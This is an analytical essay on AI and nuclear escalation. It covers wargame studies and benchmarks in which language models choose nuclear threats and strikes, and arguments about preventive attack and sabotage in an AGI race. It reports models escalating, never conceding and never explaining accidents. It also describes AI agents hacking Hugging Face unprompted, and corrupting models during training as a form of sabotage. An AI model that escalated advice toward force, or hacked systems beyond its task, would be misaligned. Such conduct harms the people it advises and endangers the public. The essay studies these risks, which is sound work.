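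No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. When they de-escalated, they used less violence but gave nothing up. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of all nuclear actions. For actions at the "tactical use" level or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28) in another.

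The models also handled accidents badly. The prompts invited them to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none clearly did, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. This is discouraging for the proposed hotline for AI incidents, which can work only if the side that had the accident is willing to explain it. A government that let a model draft its crisis messages might never send that explanation.

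### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Many news reports claimed that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, for example, reported that at least one tactical nuclear weapon was used in 20 of the 21 matches. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) instead applied the figure to signalling, which can mean just announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. But the same article quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games.

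The confusion arises because Payne's paper gives the figure of 95 per cent for two different results. It is the share of games with nuclear signalling by both sides in one passage, and the share with tactical nuclear use in a later one. Both could be true, since each could be 20 games out of 21.

However, Payne's "tactical use" category covers every action numbered 450 or higher, and two of those actions, targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850) and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning (950), are only threats. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without any nuclear strike. By Payne's account, a side made such a threat before any nuclear strike three times in the tournament. At most three of the 20 games counted as nuclear use can have qualified because of a threat alone, so at least 17 of all 21 games, or 81 per cent, probably included a nuclear strike. Accidents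 may have caused some of those strikes. Payne has published his full results, so anyone could count the deliberate ones.

The figure also doesn't measure how often the models chose nuclear weapons. Games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two sides, and a single nuclear choice was enough for a game to count. If every choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear choice. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses one of Payne's charts to make a similar point, that even the most aggressive model took actions at the "tactical use" level or above at most 11 per cent of the time.

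The rate per choice matters to a general who asks a model one question, but the rate per game is more relevant to a crisis that lasts for weeks, because a single nuclear strike could be catastrophic.

The press also misreported the accidents, in which the program replaced the models' choices at random. Jacobs wrote in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that in 86 per cent of the simulations the models themselves had chosen actions that went beyond their own reasoning.

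### Objections to the study

The most serious objection is that Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Conceding therefore lowered a side's score, but the deaths of millions of people did not, apart from the damage to its forces. A full nuclear attack could even win the game. A model playing to win had good reason to escalate, so its nuclear strikes may show that it understood the game. The prompts also encouraged escalation, for instance with warnings that backing down would look weak and lose the state its allies.

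Payne could reply that real leaders hear such warnings too, and that an anxious official might write a prompt much like his. The rules also didn't force anyone to escalate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the scenario about alliances, neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of a strategic attack and ended after 16 turns. This suggests the choice of model matters a lot, though the evidence is only a handful of games. The simplest way to test the objection would be to change the scoring so that both sides lose heavily after any nuclear strike. If the models still used nuclear weapons as often, Payne's conclusions would be much more convincing.

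Criticism of the accidents is also fair. They could only make an action more extreme, and they caused two of the three full nuclear attacks. The forum post objects that Payne nevertheless described GPT-5.2 as "willing" to launch a full attack. He does explain elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.2 never chose one.

The blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* points out that the study also had no human players. People might have escalated just as much under the same rules, so the study can't show that machines escalate more. For a rough comparison, at most 21 per cent of the groups launched a nuclear attack in one scenario of the war games about hacking nuclear command networks. That is far below the study's 81 per cent, but the scenario, the rules and the length of play were all different. Lamparth and colleagues compared models and people in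 the same crisis, but players in their game had no nuclear options.

Human players in wargames have often been very cautious, even though they risk nothing. This weakens the argument some people use to dismiss all of these experiments, which is that nothing is at stake in a role-play and a model may write about a nuclear strike as it would write a thriller. Pauly (2018) studied American wargames from the Cold War in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They knew what a nuclear war would mean and presumably brought that knowledge into the game. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control whom Jacobs quotes, says the models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them".

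A final objection is that nobody built these models to command armed forces. An army would probably adapt a model to its own doctrine, test it and limit what it could recommend, which could make it more or less cautious than the commercial version. Payne accepts in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". But he worries that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. On this view, the harm would come from advice that pushes an anxious staff towards force, especially if automation bias stops people from questioning it.

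### Later models

No published study seems to have repeated Payne's game with newer models. The closest is a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. Two experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. The team varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

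In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, conventional or nuclear threats, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Gemini was the most polarised, recommending both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

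These results look much more reassuring than Payne's, but some of the difference comes from how each study counted. If models chose a nuclear strike 2 per cent of the time, about 47 per cent of games with 31 independent choices would include at least one. The models in this study also had no opponent, no earlier moves to react to and no game to win.

Jensen and colleagues also found an effect of pressure, but a much smaller one than Payne saw in the games with deadlines. In some versions of a question, they added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. GPT-5.2, which was also in Payne's study, then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. DeepSeek's rate rose by 8.3 points, the largest increase. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a sentence about danger is different from a last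 turn on which a losing player has nothing left to try.

The models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem for armed forces than their average aggressiveness. A model's five answers to an escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that a second answer could be the opposite. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

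The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. Across all the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. But an American planner who used an AI model to predict North Korea's actions might overestimate the danger of an attack, which in Schelling's model makes striking first more tempting.

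The study has no human answers for comparison, and multiple choice leaves out much of what diplomats do. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. In the arms-control questions, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. Payne's models, in contrast, could make eight kinds of concession but never made any. This is another sign that the rules of his game, or the presence of an opponent, affected the results.

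For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows whether the escalation in such games comes from the models' training, the prompts or the rules. Each cause would need a different remedy. An army could quickly rewrite a bad prompt, but it might have to retrain or replace a model that is disposed to escalate.

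A model could also make a crisis worse without recommending anything violent. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that current systems could speed up escalation, amplify leaders' blind spots and overload them with information during a crisis. The experiments with models playing alone can't test this, because it depends on how people react to the output. A better experiment would give a model adviser to some human teams but not others, then compare how far each group escalates.

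### The wars since 2022

There is no well-documented case since 2022 of a flash war, in which machines escalate a war by reacting to each other. Governments decided to invade Ukraine, fight in Gaza and bomb Iran, and people made the known decisions to widen those wars. AI helped find targets faster, so a leader who had chosen to escalate could do more damage in a day, but that is a different problem from a flash war.

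Some recent clashes suggest that machines can make it easier for leaders to hold back. In April 2024 Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them with heavily automated air defences, and Israel answered with a small strike several days later. Restraint would have been much harder for Israeli leaders if the missiles had killed hundreds of people. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with missiles and large numbers of drones. The fighting stopped after four days, when senior officers agreed on a ceasefire by telephone.

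These cases are only weak evidence against a flash war, because one would require weapons on both sides that could answer an attack without orders, and people still controlled most of the drones in these wars. Ukraine and Russia were also already fighting a full-scale war, so an unplanned exchange of fire between a few of their drones would have changed little. The same exchange between American and Chinese drones in peacetime could matter far more. Investigators would need both sides' records of when each weapon fired to recognise such an exchange afterwards, by looking for replies that came too quickly for anyone to have approved them.

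## Whether the race for the most capable AI invites preventive attack

Governments could also go to war over AI that isn't part of any weapon. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive and lasting lead in AI has a reason to attack while it still can. Such a lead might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI) or from superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental work.

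Political scientists call an attack preventive when the attacker thinks the balance of power is moving against it and would rather fight now than later. Such an attacker may expect years of peace, whereas in Schelling's model of surprise attack, each side fears that the other is about to strike.

### When a preventive attack makes sense

The reasoning for preventive attack holds only if the rival is likely to gain a lead so large that others could never recover from it, and the government learns of this in time and can stop it without unbearable losses. The rival must also be unable to make a believable promise of restraint. Such a promise is hard to believe because the rival would make it before gaining the lead and have to keep it afterward, when nobody could punish it for breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state can't or won't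 commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on each condition. Suppose domination by a rival would do a government 100 units of harm, and bombing the rival's data centres would do it 30 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade.

| Situation | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a decisive lead, bombing has an 80% chance of stopping it | 50 | 40 |
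| Same, but only a 20% chance of a decisive lead | 20 | 34 |
| Same as the first row, but bombing has only a 50% chance of working | 50 | 55 |
| Same as the first row, but a promise of restraint halves the danger | 25 | 35 |
| Same as the first row, but retaliation raises the cost of bombing to 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Same as the first row, but with cyber sabotage that costs 5 and has a 40% chance of working | 50 | 35 |

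Bombing is better than waiting only in the first row, and any one of the next four changes makes waiting better. Sabotage fails more often than it works, but the attacker loses so little by trying it that it is still better than either waiting or bombing.

The historical record on preventive attack is mixed. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, though some prominent people recommended it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

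China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war over AGI. Such a framework can show which conditions matter, but nobody has good estimates of the variables.

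### Whether a lead would be decisive

The first condition, a large and lasting lead, is the most disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that at some level of capability an AI system will defeat anything even slightly weaker, as people who want to race to AGI seem to imagine. If capabilities came in numbered levels, they think a state might need to be at level 30 to defeat a rival still at level 15.

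Such a gap would be hard to open, partly because catching up is easier than leading. A rival can also steal the model, much as spies helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a company can keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI systems doing AI research by themselves could turn a short lead into a long one. For example, if they made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress this fast would also make the leading state more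 likely to lose control of its own AI. It would then have no advantage over anybody. This risk is a good reason not to race, but it wouldn't reassure the rival, which would also have to live with an uncontrolled AI.

To invite preventive attack, a lead in AI would also have to become a lead in weapons. An AI with superhuman engineering skill might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but a state would still have to build thousands of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to invent AGI.

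Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. Nobody could test either one realistically, and the defender would have many countermeasures. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The difficulty of finding submarines supports his argument. If he is right, the loss of 100 in the table is much too high for a country with a secure second-strike force, and the case for preventive attack mostly disappears.

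Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people, by hypothesis, can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as the threat from viruses was before modern medicine. They are right, but their point doesn't help a government estimate the danger. Acting on this reasoning alone, a government could justify attacking almost any large data centre.

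Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a frightened government could still attack, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would probably sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI, and that states expecting this would not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

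A saboteur could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model during its training, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or cut off the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think the leading projects are vulnerable to all of this. Their data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains.

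*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that governments will want to sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone recommends. It proposes that they make this less dangerous by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage, starting with mild measures, and letting rivals verify each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, but notes that they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

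### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would deter a determined state. A nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, whereas an AI developer risks losing a project that it would also lose by giving up. Suppose success is worth 100 to the developer and trying uses resources worth 10. Even if rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, trying is still worth 10 on average (20 − 10).

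Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping the project. The developer would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming methods, and would reveal its intentions if it carried on. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival, which falls well short of deterring it.

Wildeford and Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival succeeds, and that anonymous sabotage can deter too. But a saboteur that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to be careful about which projects it attacks.

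A dangerous AI project is much harder to detect than a missile launch. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold considers this a serious weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They suggest verifying chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centres. Their answer depends on the forecast that frightened governments would resort to sabotage even without MAIM. If many would otherwise have waited, a policy of sabotage would make them act on bad intelligence more often.

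The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. This would be harder to recognise than a nuclear attack on a city, because a company could approach it gradually, with AI doing perhaps 60 per cent of the research one year, 90 per cent the next and 99 per cent the year after. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no obvious point at which a government should attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

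Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years. They also think vague red lines can work. Their example is that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is weak, since potential attackers may have had other reasons to hold back. Everyone would also notice a blackout, whereas a recursion could begin without anyone outside the building knowing.

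The victim of sabotage can also restore a model from a copy and repair a data centre, but it couldn't undo the destruction of a city. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger secret weapons programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage wouldn't stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips, so developers would eventually not need huge data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, but hope it would last for some years, until governments could agree on something easier to verify.

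Hiding nuclear missiles makes a first strike less tempting, which makes both sides safer. But if an AI project becomes immune to hackers, its rivals can stop it only with missiles, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This advice is awkward for an AI company, because the same measures keep out both foreign saboteurs and criminals who want to steal the model.

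Countries with weak AI programmes have less to lose from a wider conflict over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### How racing raises the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI would leave governments less time to negotiate limits or calm a crisis, and that faster progress would give them better tools for finding each other's nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether a race or a policy of sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They think sabotage is most worth considering when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent.

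*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and colleagues (October 2026), adds that two governments unsure of each other's AI may each believe they would win a war, and that one may not know the other has already broken into its networks. Taiwan makes this more dangerous because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

Some people want the United States to race so that it can be careful later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let Washington use some of it to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The objection is strong if Chinese leaders share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence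 could do. If they expect a lead to bring only modest advantages, they have little reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race.

Experts disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. In the same collection as Fearon, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest period is a long, ambiguous approach to AGI, when governments have to guess how advanced their rivals are, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a race tends to reduce because each side wants to keep its best ideas from the other.

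### Resilience as an alternative

A government can also make a rival's lead less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI may produce, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr likewise favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats.

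If such defences cut the loss from a rival's lead in the first row of the table from 100 to 40, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20. The expected loss from bombing is 34 (30 plus a one-in-five chance of failing to prevent the expected loss of 20). The government no longer has reason to attack, even though its rival is just as likely to get ahead.

The proposal to protect AI projects conflicts with the advice of Hendrycks and Khoja. Protecting a project makes it a less tempting target for an opportunistic rival, but more alarming to a rival that believes the project threatens its survival. Secure nuclear forces avoid this problem because they protect a country without helping it dominate anyone, so they seem the better place to start.

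### The evidence of 2026

Evidence from 2026 makes the premise that AI can speed up AI research more plausible. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building new systems. But helping with engineering is still some way from doing research without people, and it doesn't show how long the acceleration would last.

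The premise that both superpowers are racing to superintelligence has less support. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such a race in China's public statements or behaviour, and see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in a race for survival would hardly do that. However, China could be hiding a larger effort.

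Some evidence suggests that sabotage is feasible. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If agents could break into an AI company without anyone telling them to attack one, a state that set out to do so probably could too. Stopping a large project for months would be much harder than breaking in. A government that found stray agents like these inside its own leading laboratory might suspect a rival of sabotage.

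No one yet knows whether AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage, or whether a nuclear-armed state would attack another to prevent it from gaining one. There is no well-documented case of a nuclear power sabotaging another's leading AI project to keep it from getting ahead. If that happened, the victim's response would be the first real evidence about whether such attacks stay limited.
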